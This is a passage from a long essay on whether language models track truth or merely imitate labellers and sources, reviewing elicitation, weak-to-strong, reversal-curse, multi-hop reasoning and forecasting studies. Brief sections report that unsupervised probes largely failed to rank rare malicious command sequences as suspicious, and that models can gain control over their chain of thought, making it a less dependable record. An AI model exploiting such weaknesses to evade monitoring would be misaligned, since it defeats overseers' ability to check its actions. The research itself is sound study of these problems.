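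The researchers then changed the training to reinforce the student's own confident predictions, even where these contradicted the labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the typical recovery on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. The change gave the student no new information about the tasks, so the extra accuracy must have come from what it had learned in pretraining, as the researchers intended. In its announcement, *Weak-to-strong generalization*, OpenAI wrote that strong models don't need to learn new tasks from scratch and that "we just need to elicit their latent knowledge".

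So these students had knowledge that their supervisors lacked, and fine-tuning on the supervisors' labels brought some of it out. But people had written about most of these subjects, and the researchers warned that pretraining on human text might make the students' abilities artificially easy to draw out. For example, the pretraining data of a student trained by a poor judge of film reviews already included thousands of reviews by good judges. So the source-reliability account could explain the result as well as the truth-tracking account does.

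### Errors that the student can learn

A student's success also depends on the kind of mistakes its supervisor makes. As with the sugar labels, a student can carry errors over to new questions only if the errors follow a pattern. If a fifth of the labels are wrong at random, a student that learns the general rule can still be right every time. If the wrong fifth follow a pattern that the student learns, it will be right only 80% of the time, and more labels from the same supervisor won't help.

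*Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) gives a general form of the theory, in which a student inherits the parts of its supervisor's error that it can represent and may filter out the rest. Two equally accurate supervisors can therefore differ in how well they teach, and which one teaches better depends on the student.

A student can therefore beat its teacher without representing truth at all. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) studies the effect in linear regressions, which fit weighted sums to data and have no earlier knowledge of the world. Earlier theories attributed the gain to the student's greater capacity, to stronger penalties on complicated solutions, or to stopping training before the student absorbs the teacher's mistakes. The last explanation matches OpenAI's results, in which students much larger than their teachers often improved at first and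 then got worse before they had seen all the labels once. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) reports the same sequence in a simple image-recognition network with plenty of data. The student corrected wrong labels early in training, but further training could undo some of the benefit.

In *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, Liu, Dong and Lei (2025) studied systematic errors directly. A teacher that has mostly seen cows in pastures and camels in deserts may use the background to tell them apart, and then mislabel a cow standing on sand. They analysed a simplified regression problem in which the share of such unusual cases can differ between the teacher's training data and the examples it labels for the student. If the two shares are equal, the student always outperforms the teacher once it has enough labels. The student's advantage tends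 to shrink as the shares move apart, and when they differ it can fail to outperform the teacher even with unlimited labels. Experiments on real classification tasks supported the theory.

As a remedy, Liu and colleagues retrained the student on the examples it was most confident about after the first round. This consistently improved results across ten teacher-student pairs, mainly on images. It presumably works because the student is more often right when it is confident, so it would help less with errors the student had learned to make confidently.

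A language model that has read thousands of pages by people who believe that sugar makes children hyperactive can represent that belief very well, so we should expect a model trained on human labels to inherit this kind of error. The OpenAI team raised the same concern about their experiments. Their large models may have had no ready representation of a small model's mistakes, whereas future models will probably represent human behaviour well, including human mistakes. The large models may therefore have avoided imitating their labeller's mistakes more easily than future models will when people do the labelling.

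### Labels without labellers

If labellers' mistakes are the problem, a developer could try doing without labellers. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, introduced internal coherence maximisation, which has a pretrained model label a set of examples itself. The examples might be proposed answers to questions, each of which needs the label "true" or "false". The method looks for the set of labels $D$ with the highest score on

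$$U(D)=\alpha\sum_i\log P(y_i\mid x_i,\text{ all the other labelled examples})-I(D)$$

where $x_i$ is an example, $y_i$ its label, and $\alpha$ a weight. The sum is high when the model can predict each label from the others. $I(D)$ counts contradictions, such as two different answers to one mathematics problem that both have the label "true". Without this term, a set in which every label was "true" could get a high score, since each label would then be easy to predict.

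Nobody can try every combination of labels, so the method searches:

1. It gives random labels to a few examples, typically eight.
2. It picks another example and gives it the label that the model finds most likely in view of the labels so far.
3. If the new label contradicts an old one, it tries the consistent alternatives and keeps the best.
4. It accepts the change if the score goes up. If the score goes down, it sometimes accepts the change anyway, but less often as the search goes on.
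5. It returns to step 2, and may relabel earlier examples.

The researchers then fine-tuned the model on its own labels or put them in its prompt. On four tasks with Llama 3.1 models, accuracy on new examples was:

| Task | The model's own labels | Reference labels |
|---|---|---|
| Is this solution to a mathematics problem right? | 77.0% | 78.1% |
| Is this answer to a TruthfulQA question true? | 90.9% | 92.0% |
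| Which of two blog posts did a man write? | 79.7% | 80.5% |
| Which of two chatbot answers is more helpful and harmless? | 68.0% | 65.5% |

The reference labels were correct in the first three tasks. In the last task, each label was one person's judgement, and the test measured agreement with the majority of four people.

The blog result goes well beyond what labellers could have taught, since five people who tried the same task averaged about 60%. The TruthfulQA result bears more directly on truth. The search settled on labels close to the facts, even though labels that marked every popular misconception as true would also be fairly coherent. Contrast-consistent search, which uses only the logical relation between a statement and its negation, reached 63.0% on the same questions.

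The method can't find a pattern that the model has no information about. Wen and colleagues imagined a person who likes poems about the sun, and made pairs of poems in which only one mentioned the sun. They prompted the model to judge which poem was better without mentioning this preference, and the method did no better than guessing. This was inevitable, because nothing in the prompt or the pretraining text indicated what this person liked. The failure does confirm that the method draws on what a model has already learned.

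Another test supports the same conclusion. Wen and colleagues took correct labels and flipped some at random until they were as accurate as the model's own. The model did worse with these labels in its prompt than with its own. The researchers suspect that the model's own labels match its understanding of the task better, even when those labels are wrong.

### How much of the gain needs the coherence

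Simpler methods produce most of the same improvement. In *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues put a few examples with random labels in the prompt. These labels carried no information about what was true, but they closed 53% to 93% of the accuracy gap between a model given no examples and one given many correctly labelled examples. Apparently much of the benefit comes from showing the model what kind of task it is doing. When the researchers also fed the model's predictions back into the prompt and removed contradictions, they closed 83% to 100% of the gap, without searching for labels that predict one another.

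The TruthfulQA score calls for particular caution because the benchmark's true answers share a style, so labels based partly on style would also predict one another. Shrivastava and colleagues found a more serious problem in the rule for contradictions, which used the correct labels. Whenever several answers to a question were all false, the rule required the model to give them all the same label. For example, one question asks for the biggest city in Europe that doesn't host its country's government, and the false answers include London, Rome and Moscow. A model that knows only that London hosts the British government can label London false, and the rule then makes it label Rome and Moscow false too.

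The researchers also had trouble reproducing the method. On the chatbot answers, the accuracy of its labels rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46%, although Wen and colleagues had confirmed the settings. A user without correct labels to compare against wouldn't know when to stop.

In the original experiments, models were trained on about 2,000 examples. When Shrivastava and colleagues used up to about 30,000, correct labels raised accuracy by roughly another 10 points, but the model's own labels mostly gave no further improvement, and in some cases accuracy fell almost to chance. The natural explanation, which they also give, is that a model learns something new from a large set of correct labels, while a small set mainly draws out what it has already learned. If so, the gains from fine-tuning on a couple of thousand true answers are weak evidence that fine-tuning creates sensitivity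 to truth, because a model trained on its own labels can do nearly as well.

### When another pattern is stronger than truth

Qiu and colleagues' theory explains why a pretrained model's sense of what fits together can stand in for labels, but patterns other than truth fit together too. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) argue in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* that earlier tests were too easy in three ways. The examples had no pattern more prominent than truth, they included similar numbers of true and false claims, and every question had an answer that the model could reach. The researchers removed these advantages one at a time and tested several kinds of prompt and probe, including some that used no labels and some trained only on easy facts about which of two numbers is larger.

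In the first test, Llama 3.1 8B received pairs of solutions to mathematics problems, one right and one wrong, with an added sentence in which a character agreed with one of the two at random. Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Most lost less than 5 points when one of the solutions had extra punctuation, and less than 2 with a change of tense. Farquhar and colleagues had already shown that a character's opinion can mislead contrast-consistent search, and here it also misled methods trained on correct labels for easier questions.

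They then used political statements labelled for both accuracy and political stance, with no correlation between the two labels. Every method's answers matched stance better than accuracy when the prompt asked about stance, and nearly every method's answers still did when the prompt asked about accuracy. Similarly, on comments from news sites, most methods detected toxicity at least as well as sexual explicitness even when the prompt asked about explicitness.

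This is a clear failure of the methods, but not necessarily evidence that the model lacks a representation of truth. An 8-billion-parameter model may not have learned whether a politician's remark about a state budget was accurate, although it can easily identify which side the remark favours. The mathematics test is stronger evidence because the same model did better on the same problems before the character gave an opinion.

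For the second test, the researchers trained methods to tell malicious sequences of computer commands from safe ones, using examples that were 99% or 100% safe. This resembles real monitoring, where attacks are rare. Almost no method ranked a safe sequence above a malicious one more than 75% of the time. The exception was the probe trained on comparing numbers, which used none of these examples. It reached 87% on Llama 3.1 70B and 67% on the smaller Llama. The larger figure is good evidence that the probe detected something more general than arithmetic. However, the prompt asked whether the commands were suspicious, so "true" here meant a correct answer to that question.

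The third test mixed mathematics with political claims about what ought to happen, such as what duties a government has. These claims have no agreed answer, so a good method would give them middling scores and give the mathematics extreme ones. Some methods ranked the mathematical solutions well, but none was much more confident about them than about the politics. Mathematics accounted for less than 60% of the variation in scores, and equal confidence on both would have given 50%.

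Canavan and colleagues tried two remedies. They trained a probe jointly on easy labelled facts and on the consistency of harder examples, so that the labels might rule out patterns unrelated to truth. They also combined many different probes, hoping that at least some tracked truth. Each remedy helped on some tests, but neither worked reliably across them. Combining probes was the only method that tracked accuracy rather than stance on the political statements.

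The study did not cover fine-tuning or weak-to-strong methods, and it replaced internal coherence maximisation with a method that takes less compute and labels about as accurately. The models answered without a chain of thought. A current model that worked through each mathematics problem would probably be less influenced by a character's opinion, but this wouldn't help with claims that it can't check by reasoning.

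### Training on a model's own true and false answers

If fine-tuning on true answers makes a model more sensitive to truth, fine-tuning on false answers should make it less sensitive, including on other subjects. In 2026 researchers tested this with the same kind of blog posts that Wen and colleagues had used. They asked Qwen 2.5 32B to reason about the author's gender for each of 400 posts and commit to an answer. The model was wrong 29% of the time, often after fluent reasoning.

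This gave them true and false training examples in the model's own words. In one comparison, they trained one copy of the model on reasoning that had reached the right answer and another on reasoning that had reached the wrong one. In the other, they trained both copies on only the 284 correct cases, but reversed the final answers for one copy and left the reasoning unchanged. They then tested the copies on unrelated topics, mainly with 90 questions about subjects that the Chinese government censors. The original model sometimes evaded these questions or gave the official line.

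Training on true answers had almost the same effect as training on false ones. All four copies gave the official line about 14 percentage points less often than the original model. The same thing happened with Gemma 3 27B. There was also no clear difference when Claude reworded the answers, or when the researchers used reinforcement learning instead of imitation. Without the copies trained on true answers, the researchers could have mistaken the 14-point change for an effect of training on falsehoods.

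A wrong guess about a stranger's gender is an honest mistake, though, and training on such mistakes may not make a model less truthful. The researchers therefore looked for answers that contradicted information the model had. They sampled 16 answers for each post and kept persuasive ones that were wrong. In 74% of these cases, a probe on the model's activations, read before it began reasoning, identified the post author's true gender. Only the copy trained on these answers gave the official line more often than before, but the effect was weak, and a separate test of lying under pressure showed no change. Telling the model during training that it was playing a deceiver had no consistent effect.

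There were only 34 of these persuasive false answers, so the 74% has a margin of error of about 15 points. Training on so few examples could also easily fail to change behaviour elsewhere. The main test had 90 questions, so a difference of a few points could also go unnoticed. A probe that can detect an author's gender from the activations doesn't show that the model treated its own answer as false.

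Even so, the results contrast with Joshi and colleagues' finding that fine-tuning a model on false answers to TruthfulQA made it less truthful about a separate set of misconceptions. The source-reliability account could explain the difference. Someone who says that a broken mirror brings seven years of bad luck probably believes other superstitions, but a wrong guess about who wrote a blog post doesn't suggest any particular type of writer. If fine-tuning had adjusted a general sensitivity to truth, training on the false guesses should also have reduced truthfulness on other questions. The two experiments used different models and tests, so the comparison is only suggestive. A direct test would fine-tune separate copies of one model on each kind of falsehood, using equal numbers of examples, and then ask every copy the same questions.

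## Whether models infer new truths or repeat written conclusions

Most of the experiments on labels used subjects that people had already written about, so a model could have learned the right answers from its training text. A better test uses a conclusion that the text doesn't state. For example, Nikola Tesla died at 86, and radon has atomic number 86, so radon is the element whose atomic number equals Tesla's age at death. Many texts state one of these facts, but hardly any combine the two. On the truth-tracking account, predicting text teaches a model how facts relate, so the model should be able to draw the conclusion anyway.

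If a model inferred a truth that no one had written down, that wouldn't refute the imitation account. A well-informed person could work out the same truth, so a model that predicted this person's words would have to work it out too. But the inference would count against simpler views on which a model only repeats or averages what it has read. For example, Evans's weighted vote of human answers couldn't produce an answer that no human had given.

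Researchers usually test for this kind of inference by making the model answer immediately. A model that first writes "Tesla died at 86" can then use that sentence like any other text in its prompt and needs to recall only one more fact. An immediate answer reveals more about how training connected the facts inside the network.

### Learning a fact in one direction

In 2023 Berglund and colleagues reported a failure they called the reversal curse. They fine-tuned models on invented facts, for example that Daphne Barrington directed *A Journey through Time*. A model fine-tuned only on sentences beginning with Barrington's name couldn't produce the answer when asked who directed *A Journey through Time*.

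People often summarise this as learning "A is B" without learning "B is A". *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that swapping the two terms doesn't always give a valid inference, since "Radon is a gas" doesn't imply that any given gas is radon. A fair test has to use the proper inverse of the relation, as the question about the director does.

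Training on more facts stated in both directions doesn't by itself teach a model to reverse the others. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) trained models on facts about 1,000 invented items, using a dataset that Lampinen and colleagues had designed for an earlier study. The training data stated almost every fact in both directions, but stated 200 of them in only one. After ordinary next-token training, accuracy on the missing directions was still close to 0%. Two other methods, which hide words anywhere in a sentence and train the model to restore them, reached 99.5% and 100%. But when the researchers never hid the item that came first in the sentence, accuracy fell to 0%.

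The training loss explains this. Training on the sentence about Barrington raises the probability of the title given her name, but the loss has no term for the probability of her name given the title. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) likewise traced the failure to word order rather than to difficulty with inverse relations, and found that training on both orders largely removed it.

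A model that answers in both directions may not have a single fact it can use both ways. Coda-Forno and colleagues found that the activations for a fact and its reverse stayed far apart. In one of the two successful methods, a linear classifier couldn't tell such a pair from two unrelated facts. The models seem to have stored the two separately, although a linear classifier could miss a nonlinear link between them.

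This result fits poorly with the idea that training builds something like a map. With one list of towns ordered from north to south, you can find both the towns north of a given town and the towns south of it. But these models learned a fact in both directions only if they saw it stated both ways. Most well-known facts appear on the web in both directions, so someone like Alice would rarely notice the weakness. Models also use facts much more flexibly when the facts are in the prompt, so the weakness lies in how training stores them.

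### Piecing a fact together from many documents

Treutlein and colleagues found in *Connecting the Dots* (2024) that a model can infer a fact that none of its fine-tuning documents state. In one of their five tasks, they fine-tuned a model on documents that each gave the distance between a known city and a city identified only by a code. No document named the coded city. The model could then say, without chain of thought, that the city was Paris, and could use this to answer other questions about it. GPT-4 was better at such tasks than GPT-3.5. Fine-tuning sometimes worked even when putting the same examples in the prompt did not.

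Models that can't reverse a sentence can still identify the city, probably because doing so lowers the training loss. A model that treats the code as another name for Paris can predict every distance in the documents from geography it has already learned, whereas storing the reverse of the Barrington sentence makes nothing else in the training text easier to predict. If this explanation is right, models learn only the inferences that help them predict more text. That fits the careful version of the truth-tracking account, but it also means that models will miss some connections between facts.

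*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) groups this with a finding by Krasheninnikov and colleagues that a model absorbs more from a source that has been reliable before. No document states the source's reliability, but inferring it helps the model predict later text.

### Combining two facts at once

The Tesla question requires combining two facts in sequence, which has been difficult for models. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) fine-tuned several models, including GPT-4o, on invented facts, so that the combined answer could not have appeared in training. With a chain of thought, the models answered well. Without one, they failed to combine two invented facts but could combine an invented fact with one from pretraining.

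In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) controlled the pretraining text as well. They trained small models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with a friend and an enemy. The models learned single facts, such as a birthday or the name of a friend, with about 97% accuracy. When asked for the birthday of someone's friend, they were right about 1% of the time.

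The researchers then added text that combined facts about some of the people. In the best version, accuracy on combined questions about those people rose to 76%, including for people left out of the later fine-tuning. For everyone else, it stayed at 1% to 2% in every version. Karmim and colleagues conclude that the models had learned associations for particular people, not a reusable way of combining facts. We would expect roughly this result from a system that repeats written conclusions. However, the models had at most 774 million parameters, and the researchers leave open whether related facts near each other in ordinary long documents could have the same effect as the added text.

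Larger models trained on general text do eventually get better at two-step questions. In *Physics of Language Models* (2026), every model scored at least 99% on a one-step question about birth years. On a simple two-step version, models with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens of general text, reached about 50%. Most of their advantage over guessing disappeared when 500 tokens of unrelated background text preceded the question.

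Commercial models have become much better at combining facts they have already learned without writing out their reasoning. Ryan Greenblatt tested this at the start of 2026 in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, using questions that chained together facts such as ages at death, atomic numbers, Nobel prizes and state mottos. Always giving the most common answer would have scored below 5%. GPT-4, from 2023, answered 9.7% of the two-step questions correctly, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 4 and 60% for Gemini 3 Pro. Gemini 3 Pro also answered 34% of the three-step questions correctly, but every model was at or near chance on four steps. Users can't switch off Gemini's reasoning, so Greenblatt had to use a workaround, and there is a small chance that the model sometimes used hidden reasoning anyway.

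These failures can occur even when a model has the facts. Studies reviewed in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) found that a network often retrieves the linking item, such as the number 86, but its later layers don't use it. The ability to reason without written steps also seems to come partly from better imitation. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that models that predict text better after pretraining are also better at this kind of reasoning.

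### Beliefs and forecasts that fit together

A model that draws inferences should also have degrees of belief that agree with one another. Imitating consistent writers doesn't guarantee this. Suppose three writers rank three towns from north to south, one as A, B, C, another as B, C, A, and a third as C, A, B. Each ranking is consistent, but two writers put A north of B, two put B north of C, and two put C north of A. A model that follows the majority on each question will give three answers that can't all be true.

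Betz and Richardson (2023), in *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning*, studied this in small models that they trained from scratch on an artificial language. Its sentences only described the order of 200 items. Every training text was consistent, but the trained models were inconsistent. In some, more than 15% of the relevant triples violated transitivity, the rule that if A comes before B and B before C, then A comes before C. Betz and Richardson suspect that pretraining combines its sources sentence by sentence, as in the example of the three writers.

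The researchers then had each model write new texts, starting from sentences it gave high probability, and trained it on what it had written. Violations of transitivity became rarer, and the probabilities came closer to obeying the multiplication rule for joint events. They next introduced a sentence that contradicted the original training texts. If the model kept training on its own writing, it accepted the sentence and adjusted many related beliefs, roughly as Bayes's theorem requires. When it trained on the new sentence and its old beliefs without writing anything new, transitivity violations more than quadrupled.

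So a network can spread the consequences of a new claim through its other beliefs, but these models did so only through further training of a particular kind. The models also adjusted to whatever sentence the researchers supplied. Nothing in the artificial language made one order of the items true, so the experiment tests only coherence.

Forecasts bring truth back in. If an event happens after a model's training data ends, the outcome can't be in the text, and anyone can later check it. This makes forecasting a fair test of Sutton's claim that language models can predict what people will say but not what will happen. Researchers usually score forecasts with the Brier score,

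$$\text{Brier}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i-o_i)^2$$

where $p_i$ is the forecast probability and $o_i$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and a forecaster who always says 0.5 scores 0.25.

Consistency can be measured long before the outcome. If a model gives a 0.6 probability that a bill will pass and 0.5 that it won't, someone could sell it a bet on each at those prices, collect 1.10 and pay out 1 whatever happened. The size of this guaranteed profit measures the inconsistency. A more demanding check uses the rule

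$$P(A\text{ and }B)=P(A)\times P(B\mid A)$$

A forecaster who assigns a probability of 0.5 to every event passes the first check, because 0.5 and 0.5 add up to 1, but fails the second, which requires 0.25 for the joint event.

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) applied such checks to a range of forecasting systems and compared the results with the systems' Brier scores. More consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate, and the correlation was strong for checks involving conditional probabilities. Combining several checks seemed to strengthen the correlation. However, a better model can have a worse Brier score just because its training data ends earlier, which complicates the comparison. The study is two years old, so its forecasters ran on models well behind current ones.

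The correlation makes consistency a useful early sign of which forecaster to trust, but it doesn't show that consistency causes accuracy, since a more capable model will probably be better at both. A forecaster who was certain of one detailed, false story about next year could pass every consistency check and still have a Brier score of 1 on the events in the story.

### When written steps produce the answer

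A chain of thought lets models make many more inferences, but the written steps may either lead to the answer or only accompany it. In the experiments with invented facts, the steps must have led to the correct answers, because models that failed when they answered immediately succeeded when they wrote out the linking fact.

The sum of uranium's atomic number and Euler's age at death is 92 + 76 = 168. In 2023 the researcher Leo Gao doubted that models would be able to answer this without written steps by 2026. Greenblatt found that Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro each did so in 128 attempts out of 128. Because both can answer without written steps, any steps they do write might play no part in the answer. A researcher could test this by changing the 76 in the written steps to 67 and letting the model continue. If the steps produce the answer, the answer should change to 159.

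Extra text can also help without containing any reasoning. When Greenblatt added the numbers from 1 to 300 after the question, Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy rose from 46% to 60% on two-step questions and from 18% to 34% on three-step questions. The model apparently used the extra tokens for computation unrelated to their content. Higher accuracy after written reasoning is therefore weak evidence that the model followed that reasoning. According to OpenAI's study, reinforcement learning and training on model-written data can also increase a model's control over what its chain of thought contains, which makes the written steps a less dependable record of how the model reached its answer.

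Where the steps do produce the answer, imitation and truth-tracking are harder to distinguish. Textbooks contain many worked multiplications, and a model that imitates the method correctly will get 1,241 × 123 right even if nobody has written down the product, because correct steps lead from true premises to a true result. This is compatible with the imitation account, but it means that imitating a sound method can produce truths that the people imitated didn't have, which is most of the truth-tracking account in such subjects.

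A sound method doesn't repair false premises, however, and the false claims implanted in *Believe It or Not* mostly survived long chains of thought.

### Conclusions that no text contained

Results from late 2026 settle whether AI systems can reach truths that are absent from their training text. Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *TheoPhysEval*, collected 50 unpublished problems from specialists in theoretical physics. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. The answers were numbers that nobody could easily guess. The researchers gave the problems to AI agents, which are models that can use tools such as a programming environment, and ran each agent once with web search and once without:

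| Agent | Solved with web search | Solved without |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 |

One problem closely resembled a published calculation about black holes in five dimensions, but was set in four. Astra answered it correctly. The weaker agents, Gemini and GLM, had web access and used the published five-dimensional formulas, which led them to the wrong answer, an example of repeating a written conclusion when the question required a new one.

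Chandra and colleagues at first marked several more of Astra's answers wrong. They then asked the experts who had set those problems to recheck them, and the experts found subtle errors in their own solutions. After the corrections, Astra's answers were right in every case. This is the most telling result because Astra gave the correct answer even where the labeller had it wrong.

Truth-tracking predicts this pattern, but the imitation account can also explain it. On that account, a model will copy a labeller's errors only if it can predict them. A slip in a long unpublished calculation is unpredictable, so the best guess at what an expert would say is still the correct answer. The result shows that Astra could work out the answers, but not whether it would repeat a mistake that most physicists shared.

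The problems also needed less originality than their difficulty suggests. Chandra and colleagues describe them as "turn-the-crank" research, in which known techniques extend an existing result. Most agents did about as well without the web, although many problems depended on formulas from particular papers. The researchers infer that the models had memorised much of the literature. The models drew new conclusions using premises and methods that came from text.

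Models have helped produce deeper results in mathematics. The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, is about a function that governs the distribution of prime numbers. On November 20, 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof found with Anthropic's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day, after volunteers confirmed that the code compiled, that the theorem it proved was exactly the standard statement of the hypothesis, and that several independently written checkers accepted the proof.

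Most mathematicians already expected the hypothesis to be true, so a model could have taken that conclusion from common opinion, but no text contained the proof. A disproof is stronger evidence that a model inferred its conclusion rather than repeated it. Chandra and colleagues cite the disproof of the unit distance conjecture among the open problems that AI agents have solved. Paul Erdős had proposed that conjecture, about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, because he expected it to hold. A system that gave the answer best supported by written opinion would have answered that the conjecture was true.

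### What imitation supplies and what checking supplies

The physics and the mathematics both came from models trained on more than imitation, since developers now also reward models for results that a program has checked. When a program runs the code or checks the proof, a model earns the most reward by being right, not by matching a labeller's opinion. For example, a program that set $x=1$ in Krestnikov's algebra problems would reject the false expansions of brackets, so training on its checks should remove them.

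The advantage depends on the quality of the check. Code that passes three tests may fail a fourth, and a mathematical answer key written by a person can contain mistakes, as the physics problems did. Lean comes much closer to an ideal check, but the volunteers still had to confirm separately that the statement of Alpöge's theorem was the intended one.

Checking also helps after training ends. Suppose a model finds a valid proof of some small theorem in one in 1,000 attempts. If it makes 5,000 independent attempts and Lean checks them all, the chance of at least one valid proof is $1-0.999^{5000}$, or more than 99%. The model and Lean together are then a very reliable source of truths, although nearly all of the model's attempts are wrong. The physics agents had no such checker, but they could write and run programs, which would have exposed some mistakes in their calculations.

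Imitation still supplied most of the material. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026), who checked the proof independently and found no errors, catalogues the published results it uses. But random attempts filtered by a checker could not have produced 17 million lines of valid argument. At each stage, something had to pick out which intermediate claims were likely to be true and worth proving. The debate about imitation depends on whether that judgement came from reading mathematics or from earlier training on checked proofs, which can't be determined from the finished proof. The clearest evidence for imitation's share is OpenAI's finding that better text prediction goes with better unwritten reasoning, but that finding covers only problems a model can solve without writing anything down.

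If checking contributes a lot, models should be strongest where checks are available. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that this is happening, with "a growing chasm" between performance on tasks with verifiable answers and performance on open-ended ones. In their first tests of agents on open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the agents' papers. Chandra and colleagues have a similar impression of physics, where agents calculate superbly but tend to propose problems that people find uninteresting, though they say they can't quantify this.

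One would expect this gap if the models' best results depend on checking, but it could have other causes. Open-ended research takes longer, and reviewers judge it on importance and presentation as well as accuracy, so they may reject a dull paper that is entirely true. The rejections also cover only one generation of agents, and Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their tests as models improve. Factual claims that no program can check, such as whether sugar makes children hyperactive, are more relevant to the question of truth. Rewarding models for correct proofs helps with those claims only if the habits they learn carry over to weighing evidence from people.

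## Experiments that could tell the accounts apart

Most of the evidence so far fits more than one account, usually because the true answer was also the one that labellers or good sources would have given. An experiment could avoid this overlap, but it would have to meet four conditions.

### What a decisive test needs

An experiment can tell the three accounts apart only if truth, labeller opinion and source style predict different answers. A single yes-or-no question can't do this, because at least two of the three will predict the same answer. The sugar question separates truth from a mistaken labeller's opinion, but not from the answer given in medical reviews. The ulcer question separates truth from old textbooks, but labellers of the time would have agreed with the textbooks. A test therefore needs several kinds of question, or questions with at least three options.

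In these experiments, the model must not have already learned the answer. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) gave an open model with 20 billion parameters pairs of competing scientific explanations and asked which one reinterpreted the findings. Three pairs came from history, such as relativity against Lorentz's aether theory, and the researchers made up the other two. The model was right 87% of the time when it saw the original names, but only 48% when meaningless names replaced them, and guessing would give 50%. It still got relativity right every time, because the formula was recognisable without the names. But memory of history can't explain the whole drop, because accuracy on the two made-up pairs also fell, from 83% to 25%. The new names probably removed useful meaning as well.

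The measure needs a known neutral value, which is the score of a model with no preference for truth. That value is 50% for Krestnikov's share of probability. It is also 50% for accuracy on yes-or-no questions if "yes" is the true answer to half of them.

Researchers also need to write down what each account predicts before they train any models. On TruthfulQA, truthfulness first fell as models grew and later rose, and the imitation account could explain both trends.

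### An invented world with lawful facts

Suppose a program writes text about an invented country with thousands of bells. Heavy bells ring low and light ones high, but the labellers believe that yellow bells ring low and grey ones high. Colour and weight are unrelated, so the labellers are right about half of the bells by chance.

The pretraining text contains three kinds of document:

- Chronicles are accurate about founders, dates and weights. They are also right about the pitch of northern bells, but they follow the colour rule for southern ones.
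- Letters are wrong about most subjects, including pitch.
- Logbooks never mention pitch, but they record how far away shepherds heard each bell. In this country, low notes carry further.

A model could learn from the northern data that bells heard at a great distance ring low. The southern logbooks would then show that heavy bells ring low there too, regardless of what is written in the chronicles.

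Next, the researchers fine-tune the model on 1,000 labelled answers. The 100 answers about pitch follow the colour rule, so about 50 are wrong. The other 900 are about other subjects and are all correct. The labellers wrote none of the pretraining text. If they had, the model could treat them as one more kind of source, and the imitation and source-reliability accounts would make the same prediction.

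The test uses 400 bells whose weight and colour appear in the text but whose pitch and hearing distance do not. There are 100 bells for each combination of weight and colour, half of them in each region. Truth and labeller opinion agree on the heavy yellow bells and the light grey ones. They differ on the other 200. If the model applies whichever rule it has learned correctly 90% of the time, the expected percentages of true answers are:

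| | 200 bells, labellers right | 100 northern bells, labellers wrong | 100 southern bells, labellers wrong | All 200 bells, labellers wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 90% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Source reliability | 90% | 90% | 10% | 50% |
| Truth-tracking | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Guessing | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The sampling error on 200 independent answers at 50% accuracy is $\sqrt{0.5\times0.5/200}$, or about 3.5 percentage points, so a model that guesses would usually score between 43% and 57%, far from the 10% of an imitator and the 90% of a truth-tracker. A model that follows the chronicles also averages 50%, so the researchers have to report the two regions separately to tell it apart from a guesser. Each region has only 100 of these bells, which raises the error to 5 points, but that is still small compared with a gap of 80 points. A single score for all 400 bells would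 be less useful because it would reduce the gap between imitation and truth-tracking from 80 points to 40.

These sampling errors are too small if answers depend on one another, as they will when many come from one law. Suppose the 200 answers came from ten laws, 20 for each, and answers under the same law had a correlation of 0.5. The variance would then be $1+19\times0.5=10.5$ times as large, and the sampling error would rise from 3.5 points to about 11.5. Adding more bells under the same laws would hardly reduce it, so the researchers would need more laws, and more models trained separately on different worlds.

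The main confound is that one rule may be easier for a network to learn than the other. The researchers can check for this by building a mirror world in which colour determines pitch but the labellers believe that weight does. A model that predicts pitch from weight in both worlds is biased towards weight rather than truth.

A model can also predict well without learning the underlying law. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (Zhang, 2026), a Chinese newspaper report on whether AI can match Einstein's discoveries, describes a test by the MIT computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan and colleagues. They gave a model several simulated planetary systems that obeyed Newton's laws, and it produced a different, wrong law of gravity for each. MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* (2025) draws a parallel with Kepler, who could predict where the planets would appear decades before Newton explained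 why. Testing a model on bells heavier than any in its training text would help show whether it had learned a general rule.

Krestnikov's experiments come closest to this design, but they had no separate labellers and no sources of differing reliability. Krestnikov's proposed fixes would also be useful here, including choosing the problems in advance so that every version of the corpus uses the same ones, and saving the absolute probability of each answer. The weak-to-strong experiments had mistaken labellers, but they covered subjects where the student's training data usually included good human writing, whereas here no document gives the right pitch for southern bells except by luck.

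### Truth in an unreliable style

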